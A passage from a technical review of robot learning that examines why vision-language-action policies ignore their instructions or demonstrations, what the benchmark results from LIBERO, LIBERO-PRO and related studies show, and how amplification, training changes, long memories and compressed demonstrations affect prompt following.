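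In the example, "gambled and won" couldn't be a group, because it would reveal the outcome of the gamble. "Played safe" and "gambled" could be groups, with averages of 5 and 1. No recording would be labelled 10 any more, so the highest available target would be 5, which would lead to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested the method on tasks where the best possible average score was 1. In a gambling task similar to the one above, it scored 1.0, compared with −0.02 for ordinary return conditioning. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary conditioning, which did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. The method depends on learning to predict the environment, so it may fail where such learning is difficult.

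Paster and colleagues' theory also applies to goals defined by a final state. Suppose a robot tosses a mug towards a tray 50 times, and the mug lands there upright once. Goal relabelling turns the lucky toss into a demonstration of getting the mug onto the tray. It labels the other 49 tosses with wherever the mug ended up, so the examples for the tray don't show that tossing usually fails. This does little harm if the data contain many careful placements, which would far outnumber the lucky tosses. Paster and colleagues didn't test their repair on visual goals.

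Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a related idea to train a robot. One network learns to estimate how well an attempt will go from any moment. The designers mark an action as good if the attempt then goes better than estimated. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the mark as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the prompt always includes the "good" mark.

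Applying this to the gamble would remove most of the problem. The average return in the data is 3, so all 500 safe choices and only the 50 winning gambles count as good. A policy prompted for a good action would choose the safe option about 91% of the time and earn about 4.6 on average. The remaining error comes from judging each gamble by its actual payoff, which depends partly on luck.

On some of the robot's hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the full training method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also used new recordings and human corrections, so the marks may account for only part of the improvement.

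The quality labels in *π0.7* rely more on human judgement. People rate each recording from 1 to 5 and mark segments that contain mistakes, such as a failed grasp, so the labels cover only what those people noticed. If they didn't count a hand on the hot side of a mug as a mistake, asking the model for no mistakes won't prevent it.

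## Why do some robots ignore their instructions?

A policy uses its prompt only if it learned to in training. The robot in the *LIBERO-PRO* test had apparently learned a shortcut instead, since it went for the salad dressing even when its instruction read "xxx". The usual explanation is that the training data made instructions unnecessary. If the mug goes onto the tray in every recording of a certain table, a policy can predict the right actions from the camera image, and reading the instruction would hardly improve its predictions.

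### How much can an instruction add to the image?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, turn this explanation into an inequality. The letters v, ℓ and a stand for the image, the instruction and the action. H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and anything after the bar is already known. The information that the instruction adds about the action is the drop in uncertainty about the action once the instruction is known as well as the image:

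I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

Information is symmetric, so the action reveals exactly as much about the instruction as the instruction does about the action:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The last step holds because the uncertainty about the instruction can't be negative. The instruction therefore can't add more information about the action than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known.

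Suppose 100 recordings start with the same view of a mug and a vase. If the instruction is always to move the mug, the limit is 0 bits. If the instruction is to move the mug in 98 recordings and the vase in two, the limit is 0.14 bits. With 50 of each, it is 1 bit, and with ten equally common tasks, it is 3.3 bits.

The training loss measures the same quantity. The lowest average loss a policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ) with the instruction and H(a | v) without it, so with 98 mugs and two vases, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest average loss by at most 0.14 bits per recording. If a policy ignores the instruction and picks each task as often as it occurred in training, its loss rises by about 0.03 bits on each mug recording and 5.6 bits on each vase recording, but the vase recordings are too rare to raise the average much. When a user asks this policy for the vase, it picks the vase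 in only 2% of attempts.

The instruction can add less information as an episode goes on, because once the gripper is close to the mug, the image shows which task is under way. Even in a scene with many possible tasks, the instruction therefore matters mainly at the points where the tasks require different actions. This fits what Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Language Matter?* When they translated the LIBERO benchmark's instructions into ten languages, success rates fell by 30–50%. Some steps depended strongly on language and caused most of the failures, while others hardly depended on it. The drop also shows that these policies don't ignore language completely, since translation would make no difference if they did.

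The inequality proves that a policy can ignore the instruction and still do almost as well in training, but not that it will ignore it. Xu and colleagues add that a policy that doesn't use language is simpler, so training from a random initialization tends to find it first. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from trained policies.

### Why high benchmark scores hid the problem

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with all instructions hidden. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO.

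| Part of LIBERO | Tasks per scene | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | One | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | One | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | Ten | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The policy that never receives instructions still averages about 71% over the four parts. On Goal, however, it does no better than chance, like the small robot controller described earlier.

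The other policy's results on Goal show that it responds to its instructions, but not that it understands them. LIBERO tests policies on the tasks and sentences they trained on, so a policy only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, and ten arbitrary code words would work equally well. A policy that used only the image in three parts of LIBERO and treated the instruction as a label in the fourth would already average about 93%, so a score above 95% is little evidence that a policy understands its instructions.

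Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on large collections of real-robot recordings. They call the final training losses comparable, at 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, which they count as evidence for the shortcut. But the version with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of attempts in the same simulator, so the instructions seem to have made a large difference on this more varied data.

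### The same scene with a new instruction

If a policy does well without instructions, the instructions were unnecessary. Testing whether a policy trained with instructions follows them requires changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some tasks involve an object that had only been part of the background, and others involve an object that was absent from the LIBERO training data. The benchmark measures how often the robot completes the requested task and how often it completes the scene's old training task instead.

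| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO, instruction removed | LIBERO-CF, requested task | LIBERO-CF, old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots often did a different task successfully, so these failures don't just reflect clumsiness. To test whether the familiar object was distracting them, Fang and colleagues removed it from 15 of the tasks and kept the instructions the same. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the policy could evidently do many tasks that it often failed when the familiar object was in view.

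In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) looked at which part of the instruction the policy misses. They wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, checked in the simulator that each was physically possible, and ran π0.5 on each one 20 times. The policy succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changes | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 29.3% |
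| Place to put it | On the stove instead of the plate | 0% |
| Which of several identical objects | The bowl beside the plate, not the one beside the ramekin | 11.0% |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 31.7% |

With a new place in the instruction, the policy failed all 260 attempts across 13 tasks. The result for a new action comes from only three tasks. Success with a new object ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task, and Hou and Zhao suspect that the policy did well when the new instruction resembled one from training.

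### Demonstrations can be ignored too

The inequality applies to any kind of prompt, so a demonstration also adds nothing if the image already shows what the task is. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, which introduced ICRT, a policy prompted with recordings of a remotely controlled robot. They wanted to train it on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, but many DROID scenes allow only one task, for example because they contain a single object.

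They therefore recorded 1,098 episodes of 29 tasks, in scenes that always allowed more than two tasks. The tasks used six kinds of movement, such as poking, stacking and opening drawers. Each training sequence consisted of up to five episodes of the same task. The first one or more episodes served as the prompt, and the policy learned to predict the actions in the rest.

The test had 12 new tasks, half of them poking and half pick-and-place, with five attempts at each. The number of distracting objects varied, and the scene always differed from the one in the prompt. A correct pick with a wrong placement earned half credit.

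| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DROID, then the new recordings | 79.2% |
| New recordings only | 73.3% |
| DROID only | 0% |
| Both, with the policy also learning to predict the prompt's actions | 22.5% |

The DROID-only policy made no progress on any task, even in scenes without distractors, so it may have been unable to control this robot with these objects. Fu and colleagues instead take the 0% as a sign that scenes with several tasks are crucial. A fairer comparison would use the same number of recordings from the same laboratory, but with one task per scene.

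The last row is better evidence because only the training objective changed. Nothing comes before the first recording in a sequence, so a policy that has to predict the actions in that recording must guess the task from the image. Fu and colleagues suspect that learning to guess this way taught the policy to ignore prompts. If they are right, Gato's training may have had a similar effect, since three quarters of its sequences had no prompt.

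In *Any2Act*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a robot follows its demonstration. They trained a policy that receives both an instruction and a demonstration, using pairs of recordings of the same task. The pairs came from 1.2 million recordings of 10,000 tasks in homes, shops, offices and other places. They left the instruction out of a fifth of the training samples so that the demonstration would remain the main source of information about the task.

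In an experiment on a real robot, the instruction stayed the same while the demonstration either matched it or conflicted with it, for instance by showing another object or another order of steps. Each of the six tasks had 50 trials with each kind of demonstration. With matching demonstrations, the robot completed the instructed task in 67.3% of trials and followed the instructed order in 96.3%. With conflicting demonstrations, these figures fell to 23.7% and 43.3%. When the task was to pour water, the robot followed the instructed order in only 12% of trials.

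Ren and colleagues conclude that the policy does what the demonstration shows. The change in order supports this well, but they counted success only on the instructed task, so some of the drop in success could come from confusion between two conflicting prompts. The instruction or the scene also still had some influence, since the robot picked up the requested canister of crisps in 42% of trials with a conflicting demonstration.

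The demonstration contributed to the policy's success. On 12 new tasks, the full policy succeeded in 65.1% of trials, compared with 26.2% for a version trained on the same data without demonstrations. The designers used recordings from routine data collection. With 10,000 tasks, many scenes probably looked alike, so the image alone often didn't show which task to perform. Training also seems to affect which prompt a policy follows when prompts conflict. In *JEDI*, the instruction usually overrode the demonstrated order.

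### When the instruction recalls a place

A policy can respond to its prompt and still go to the wrong object. Fang and colleagues' results hint at this. In the scenes for long tasks, π0 completed the old task in 15.6% of attempts without an instruction, but in 63.1% when it was instructed to do something else. It apparently needed an instruction to start acting, but the instruction didn't have to match the task. The comparison is imperfect because an empty instruction is unlike anything in π0's training.

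In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where six vision-language-action models (VLAs) first closed the gripper. Five closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training, even though the other object now stood there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

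Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the place of the scene's original task, so the instruction hardly affected them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in its own training scene. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut, in which the words trigger a familiar movement and the robot doesn't use the image to find the object.

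The inequality also explains this shortcut, with the roles reversed. If the milk stands in the same place in every training recording that mentions it, the instruction alone determines its position. Looking for the milk then adds no information, and a policy can learn to associate "milk" with a place on the table.

This result seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0.5 mostly carried out the scene's old task. The choice of instructions may account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked for objects that had their own training tasks, so each name was already associated with a familiar place. Many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that had appeared only in the background during training.

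π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words for it to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. (Attention weights set how much information one token takes from another.) To see whether this information reached the arm, they cut connections inside the model. The instruction can affect the actions through the image tokens, which take in the object's name and so help to locate it, or directly, when the part that generates the actions reads the words.

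A stricter count excluded closes that might reflect another familiar place. By that count, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, compared with none when the connection through the image was cut and 64 when the direct connection was cut. The model was therefore using the image, but the direct connection often sent the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, the model still made 199 of 200 reaches with the direct connection cut, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the conflict.

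### Amplifying the instruction

The cheapest repairs leave the trained policy as it is. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and another without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 cm left, towards the mug, without an instruction, and 4 cm left when told to take the vase on the right. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 9 cm and the gripper moves only 1 cm left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 18 cm and the gripper moves 8 cm right. Increasing ω has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the action, and too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate.

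On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained policy supplied the action without the instruction. The rate at which the robot did the old task fell from 60.9% to 43.5% and 36.2%, respectively. These drops were larger than the gains in success, so the robot often stopped doing the old task without completing the instructed one.

The method also amplifies any instruction shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 attempts without the guidance and in 5 with it, because the arm went more often to where the can had been. Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), measures the effect of each connection by cutting it, then strengthens the effect that passes through the image and removes the direct effect. With PSG, the robot reached a carton of milk in 46 of 50 attempts, up from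 0. PSG didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, and the model's attention showed little sign that it had located the bottle.

### Changing how the policy trains

Lian and colleagues build a similar contrast into training. Besides imitating the recorded actions, their policy tries to increase

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

An action scores well if it is more probable given the image and the instruction than given the image alone. For example, an action scores 1 bit if its probability is 0.9 with the instruction and 0.45 without it, and 0 if the two probabilities are equal. In the simulator that looked different from the recordings, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A version with the extra tokens the method needs, but without this comparison, reached 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the comparison. On RoboCasa, the gain was smaller, from 47.8% to 52.6%.

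Xu and colleagues blame the part of a VLA that generates the actions. The part that processes images and text has usually been trained on huge amounts of both, whereas the action module starts with random weights. Their method, APT, first trains the action module on images and actions without instructions. It then adds layers that process the instruction and trains the whole policy. The idea is that once the module has learned everything it can from the images, the loss can fall further only if the policy uses the instruction.

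The inequality limits both methods. Averaged over the training data, the score in LangForce equals the information the instruction adds, and the second stage of APT can't reduce the loss by more than that amount. Both methods can only make better use of ambiguity already in the data, so if every scene allowed exactly one task, they would have nothing to learn from.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the first stage on a simulated pick-and-place task with four objects in every scene.

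| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The gains are large, but the one-stage policy was already following instructions. It was right 88% of the time, while picking at random among four objects would be right about a quarter of the time. The gains therefore don't show that APT stops a policy from ignoring its instructions. Here the first stage mostly helped with unfamiliar things.

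*LIBERO-PRO* tests the shortcut more closely. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, LangForce averaged 21% success when the instruction changed but only 7% when the objects moved. π0.5 averaged 1% when the instruction changed and 21% when the objects moved. A policy that depends more on the words may depend less on where things are, which is what an instruction shortcut would produce. APT averaged about 28% in both cases.

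Zhang and colleagues later compared several repairs on three of the four parts of *LIBERO-PRO*. One of them, RSS, also strengthens the instruction's influence relative to a prediction made without it. The version they tested needs extra training.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with amplified instruction | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
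| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| APT | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |

With changed instructions, π0.5 scored 1% in one paper and 29.6% in the other, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable. In the later comparison, APT does barely better than π0.5 with changed instructions and worse with moved objects. But APT is a different model with different training data, so this is weak evidence about the value of its first stage. None of the repairs raises a policy's success rate to 50% under either change.

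### Giving the policy a reason to listen

More varied data would remove the cause, and Lian and colleagues call it the fundamental solution. They recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, but note that replacing existing data would be expensive.

Hou and Zhao found that further training can go wrong. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, but they attributed this gain to memorisation. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they added the other 39 original tasks to this mixture, success on the new tasks was only 4%. Training on 16 new tasks from several kinds of scene lowered success from 26.2% to 6.2%.

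Hou and Zhao go too far when they conclude from these figures that VLAs have a fundamental limit. π0.5 scores 98% on the Goal part of LIBERO, where it has to tell ten tasks apart in the same scene. The training itself may have been the problem, because Hou and Zhao updated only a small set of added weights on a single consumer graphics card and used demonstrations generated by a script.

Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results in a small test on a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table shows the combined results for four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each.

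| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | With amplified instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than amplification did, and the combination worked best. The numbers are small, but they fit the inequality. A few recordings of a second task are enough to make the instruction informative, and amplification then acts on a larger difference.

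Several tasks per scene would not remove the instruction shortcut if each object were always in the same spot. The objects' positions also have to vary, as they did in SimpleICL's training pairs.

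## Do robots use demonstrations better when they can remember more?

Varied training data can lead a policy to use its prompt, but a demonstration also has to fit into the context window. Gato's window holds 1,024 tokens. Based on the dataset sizes Reed and colleagues report, the average episode is longer than that in every control environment Gato trained on. The averages range from about 2,800 tokens in Procgen, a set of simple video games, to about 142,000 in Playroom, a simulated room. A block-stacking episode takes about 62,000 tokens, roughly 60 times the window's length.

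Gato's small context window could explain why prompts gave it no significant gain in new environments. A window of a million tokens would hold 16 complete stacking demonstrations. If window size was the main obstacle, models with large windows should be much better at learning tasks from demonstrations.

### Hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight language models from 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. The models played tic-tac-toe, chess and the Atari game Phoenix, solved crosswords, moved through a grid and controlled a simulated cheetah. Their prompts contained up to 512 complete expert episodes and up to a million tokens. The prompts didn't explain the rules, so the models had to work out the task from the demonstrations, sometimes helped by a list of legal actions.

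More demonstrations usually made little difference. In chess, the models lost almost every game against the weakest version of the program Stockfish, however many expert games they had seen. In crosswords, most models' scores stayed about the same, and those of o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell. In Phoenix, almost every model did slightly better with one demonstration than with none, but the Gemini models, the only ones that could fit more than one, did not improve further. Only some models improved steadily, and only on tic-tac-toe, the grid and the cheetah.

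When the test repeated the episode in the prompt, every model except o1-mini replayed it well, so most of them could read a demonstration. The models had more trouble applying demonstrations to a new starting position.

These results are better evidence about learning a skill than about identifying a task. A language model trained on text about chess can recognise the game from a few moves. On the Bayesian account, those moves leave little uncertainty about the task, so another hundred games could help much only by teaching the model to play better, which is a different use of the prompt.

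### One demonstration made GPT-6 Astra worse

Much stronger models have appeared since then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let language models control two simulated robot arms. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the position of the arms, and chooses where a gripper should go. Ordinary software then plans the movement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. The best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard in September 2026 succeeded in 19.3%.

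The researchers then added one demonstration to the prompt, recorded in a different layout of the same task. One version of the demonstration consisted of camera images and gripper positions, in the coordinates Astra uses for its commands, and the other was a written description of the movement. They tested 34 tasks in ten layouts each and compared the results with Astra's earlier attempts at the same 340 layouts.

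| Tasks | No demonstration | Images and positions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 22.9% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| 15 tasks without any earlier success | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 19 tasks with at least one earlier success | 41.1% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

With image demonstrations, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. If demonstrations made no difference and the attempts were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this drop could be chance. With text demonstrations, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, which is very unlikely to be chance. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the tasks were selected for their earlier successes, so a repeat would probably have gone worse even without demonstrations.

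Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Astra may already interpret the tasks correctly and fail because its movements are imprecise, which a demonstration doesn't fix. It may also copy positions that were right only in the demonstrated layout, as a policy did in the SimpleICL experiments. They tested neither explanation, and the format of the demonstrations or the longer prompt could also explain the result.

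The first explanation is plausible because the prompt already contained an instruction, a task description and the benchmark's scoring stages, which left little ambiguity for a demonstration to remove. But this explains only why demonstrations didn't help. Something else must have made the results worse, at least with text.

A smaller experiment on real robots had the opposite result. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, asked Astra to pick up a red towel and a notebook. It failed in all six attempts without a demonstration and succeeded in four of six after seeing a video of a person doing the task. The average number of decisions per attempt also fell, from 96 to 77 for the towel and from 94 to 67 for the notebook. When asked to unscrew a bottle cap, Astra succeeded in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with a robot video,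 and all three when the prompt also contained the robot's recorded actions.

With three attempts per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the two sets of results are compatible. Towels and notebooks lie flat and are awkward to grip, so the video may have shown a technique that Astra would not have found by itself. Cheng and colleagues also reduced each video to selected frames, 13 for the bottle, so the gains did not come from filling a long window.

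### How a longer history can mislead

A larger window also lets a policy see more of its own past, which can cause it to repeat itself. Suppose in a recording of 400 timesteps, the gripper closes once around a mug and later opens once. A policy that always repeats the previous gripper command predicts the right command in 398 of 400 timesteps, or 99.5%, without using any information about the mug. When controlling a robot, this policy would never close the gripper, because the previous command would always be "open".

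The policy uses the previous command as a shortcut here, much as a policy that ignores its instructions uses the look of the scene. Removing past actions from the input doesn't fully solve the problem, because earlier camera images also show how the arm has been moving. This is known as causal confusion, where the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it.

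Even a single earlier image can hurt performance. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) added one to the input of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, and its average score for assembling a toy vehicle fell from 57% to 39.5%. They suspect that misleading correlations of this kind caused the drop, but they didn't isolate the cause. But the same change raised the number of complete successes in assembling electrical circuits from 3 to 8 out of 20.

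Ruoss and colleagues found a similar tendency in language models, which often repeated actions. This hurt their scores in Phoenix, where holding down the fire button produces only one shot, and no model did better than random play. But showing the models their own earlier actions mostly improved their scores across the benchmark, so hiding the history is not a general remedy.

A policy can also draw the wrong conclusion about its task from its own mistakes. This is the self-delusion that Gato's designers worried about, and Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed it in 2021. When a model reads a recording of an expert, Bayes' rule gives

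p(task | history) ∝ p(task) · Π p(o_t | past, task) · π(a_t | past, task)

where o_t is an observation, a_t is an action and Π multiplies the terms for all timesteps. The action terms belong in the formula because the expert knows the task and reveals it by acting. When the policy chooses the actions itself, they reveal nothing about the task that it didn't already know. The correct formula then leaves them out:

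p(task | history) ∝ p(task) · Π p(o_t | past, task)

Suppose a prompt makes it 95% likely that the task is to lift the red block and 5% likely that it is to lift the blue one. In the training recordings, experts move towards the correct block 90% of the time and towards the other one 10% of the time. The robot then happens to make two moves towards the blue block. If the policy treats these moves as an expert's, the weight for blue is 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405 and the weight for red is 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0095. The probability of blue rises to 81%, although it should still be 5%.

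A clearer prompt gives some protection against the robot's own mistakes. If it makes red 99.99% likely, the same two moves raise the probability of blue to only 0.8%. But this protection lasts only while the demonstration stays in memory. As Gato's prompt drops out of the context window, the robot's own moves make up a growing share of the evidence. A longer window would keep both the demonstration and the mistakes.

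### Long histories work better than expected

Most robot policies use only the current image or a few recent ones, partly because earlier researchers found longer histories unreliable. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of longer histories by training nearly 200 diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into a sequence of actions. Each policy learned a single task, and the researchers varied the length of the history, the amount of training data and the network design.

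Longer histories made no difference when robots learned to lift an object, a task that needs no memory, even with little data. On another such task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, longer histories lowered success when data were scarce, but the gap with shorter histories shrank as the researchers added data.

Two other tasks require memory. The robot moves a block from one of several places to the centre, goes to a neutral position and then has to return the block to where it came from. It pushes the block in one task and grasps it in the other. Policies with short histories have no record of where the block started. Longer histories greatly improved success, although the pushing task needed more data than the grasping task before the benefit appeared.

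To find out why policies failed, Agarwal and colleagues counted how often the robot returned the block to any of the possible places, and how often that place was the right one. When policies with long histories returned the block to one of these places, it was usually the right one. Most of their failures therefore came from handling the block rather than remembering where it belonged. With little training data, these policies probably overfitted to the recordings and then performed poorly when the robot strayed from them.

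The network design also mattered. A common transformer-based design failed badly in many of the tests, while a convolutional network that could attend to each past timestep separately did much better. Agarwal and colleagues think the design could explain some of the earlier criticism of long histories. They also found that, with little data, training on a mixture of history lengths brought long-history policies up to the level of the best short-history ones.

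On a real robot, a policy with 92 timesteps of history learned from 100 demonstrations to scoop marshmallows into a bowl exactly twice and then press a button. The bowl could already contain marshmallows, so the policy had to remember how many times it had scooped.

These results weaken the case against long histories, but they don't show that a robot can learn a new task from a long prompt. Each policy handled only one task and received no demonstration when it ran. The longest history in simulation was 80 timesteps, a fifth of the length of one of Gato's stacking episodes.

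### Eight thousand timesteps of memory

RoboTTT has a much longer memory and can use a demonstration. Jiang and colleagues built it by adding a small network f to each of the 16 layers in GR00T N1.7's action module. These networks store the history in their weights W, which continue to change while the robot works. At each timestep, the policy computes a key K, a value V and a query Q from its current input. It then takes one training step that makes f better at predicting the value from the key:

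W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇‖f(K_t; W_{t−1}) − V_t‖²

The step size is η, and ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The policy retrieves information by computing f(Q_t; W_t). Because f always has the same size, choosing an action takes no longer after five minutes than after five seconds. During ordinary training, the policy learns which information to put into K, V and Q, and therefore what to remember.

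RoboTTT fits the definition of in-context learning only loosely, because some of its weights change during use. But these weights serve as its memory and reset to the same starting values before each episode, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The researchers trained versions of RoboTTT with histories of different lengths, up to 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes. On three assembly tasks, the version with 1,000 timesteps averaged 43.9% and the one with 8,000 averaged 71.5%. The final training on each task used only 1,000 timesteps, so the difference must come from the earlier, more general training. In the main tests, RoboTTT completed a ten-stage task that takes about five minutes in 2 of 10 attempts, and the other policies never completed it.

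Longer training histories did not help every kind of memory. For comparison, the researchers built a model that replaced the small networks with Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a simpler memory that also has a fixed size. This model's scores did not steadily improve with longer histories.

The two models also differed when they had to follow a demonstration. The robot watched a video of a person assembling a circuit in a configuration absent from its training data, then had to build the same circuit. The instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video identified the configuration. RoboTTT succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GDN failed in all ten, picking up the wrong components or using them in the wrong order. Both models had room for the video, so the difference came from how they stored and used it.

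This is good evidence that RoboTTT follows the video, but less clear evidence that it needs 8,000 timesteps to do so, because the reported comparison doesn't include a version with a shorter memory. The training also prepared the policy for this kind of task, with 5 to 20 human videos for each of 20 other circuit configurations.

### Learning from recorded mistakes

Recordings of experts contain few mistakes, so a policy trained on them has little chance to learn what to do after one. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 recordings in which the robot tried to assemble the toy vehicle and a person took over whenever it made a mistake. The usual method trains the policy on the person's corrections and discards the mistakes. RoboTTT instead keeps the mistakes in the history but trains the policy to predict only the corrections.

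This raised RoboTTT's score by 36% and GDN's by 29%, compared with an average of 13% when the two models trained on the corrections alone. Most of the gain came from recovering after wrong actions. For example, when the drill missed a screw, RoboTTT raised the arm, realigned it and tried again.

In the example with the blocks, a policy trained this way would have seen mistaken moves towards the blue block followed by a return to the red one, so such a move would no longer have to mean that blue is the target. However, the experiment covered only one task, so it doesn't show whether the method stops a policy from switching to the wrong task.

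Astra sometimes corrected itself without such training. Zhang and colleagues reversed the coordinates for Astra's commands without explaining the change, although the permitted ranges in the tool description gave a clue. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight layouts that it had solved under normal conditions. In one successful attempt, it noted after a few moves that it had confused forwards and backwards. This kind of correction infers how the robot moves from the history, and that inference is sound even when the policy chose the actions itself.

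### Compressing a demonstration

Designers can shorten the demonstration instead of extending the memory. *JEDI* samples eight images and 128 robot states and actions from each recording, then compresses them into a small set of vectors. The policy can store these vectors and combine them with vectors from other demonstrations. Deciding what to keep is difficult, because a compressor that learns only from how well the policy predicts actions can discard details that the policy could have used.

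*JEDI* therefore also trains the compressor to help predict what the robot's camera will show at the next important moment, such as when the gripper closes. Much of that image is predictable from the current one, so a further loss makes the compressor include information specific to the demonstration:

max(0, m + error with the right demonstration − error with a wrong one)

The loss is zero only if the wrong demonstration makes the prediction worse by at least the margin m. Some wrong demonstrations show a different task, and others show the same task done in another way. The table shows the effect of adding each part. The column for the demonstrated goal gives the share of attempts in which the robot reached the demonstrated goal when that goal differed from the scene's default and there was no instruction.

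| Training of the compressor | Success, one demonstration | Success, eight demonstrations | Followed the demonstrated goal | Followed the demonstrated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 67.1% | 64.2% | 34.1% | 52.2% |
| With image prediction | 73.4% | 78.1% | 46.3% | 56.2% |
| With demonstrations of other tasks | 72.2% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| With other ways of doing the task as well | 79.8% | 80.2% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

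The demonstrations of other tasks taught the policy to follow the goal but hardly affected whether it followed the order. To learn that, it needed examples of the same task done differently. This matches the lesson from SimpleICL's training pairs that a policy learns to use a feature when training makes it matter. This would not have been clear from the success rates alone, because adding demonstrations of other tasks slightly lowered them.

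With the full training, success was almost the same with eight demonstrations as with one. The choice of demonstrations mattered more. When the available recordings had varied layouts, eight chosen at random gave 55.1% success, while the eight that best predicted what happened in the others gave 74.0%. On a real robot, however, using eight videos of a human hand instead of one raised success on new tasks from 15 to 21 out of 25.

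### Showing only the part the robot needs

A robot about to grip a mug needs to see how the person in the demonstration video gripped it, but not how they later placed the spoon. In *HOST*, the policy first estimates how far through the task it is. It then uses the next part of the human video to predict what its own cameras should show, and works out its actions from that prediction.

With one human video per task, the policy averaged 62% success on new tasks. Two earlier methods used the same videos and base network, and the better one scored 43 percentage points lower. Policies trained further on 50 robot demonstrations of each task reached at most 56%. The comparison with the earlier methods suggests that, besides having the whole video, the policy has to match each moment of its own work to the right moment in the video. It first had to learn to do this from about 193,000 robot recordings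 and 5,800 human videos.

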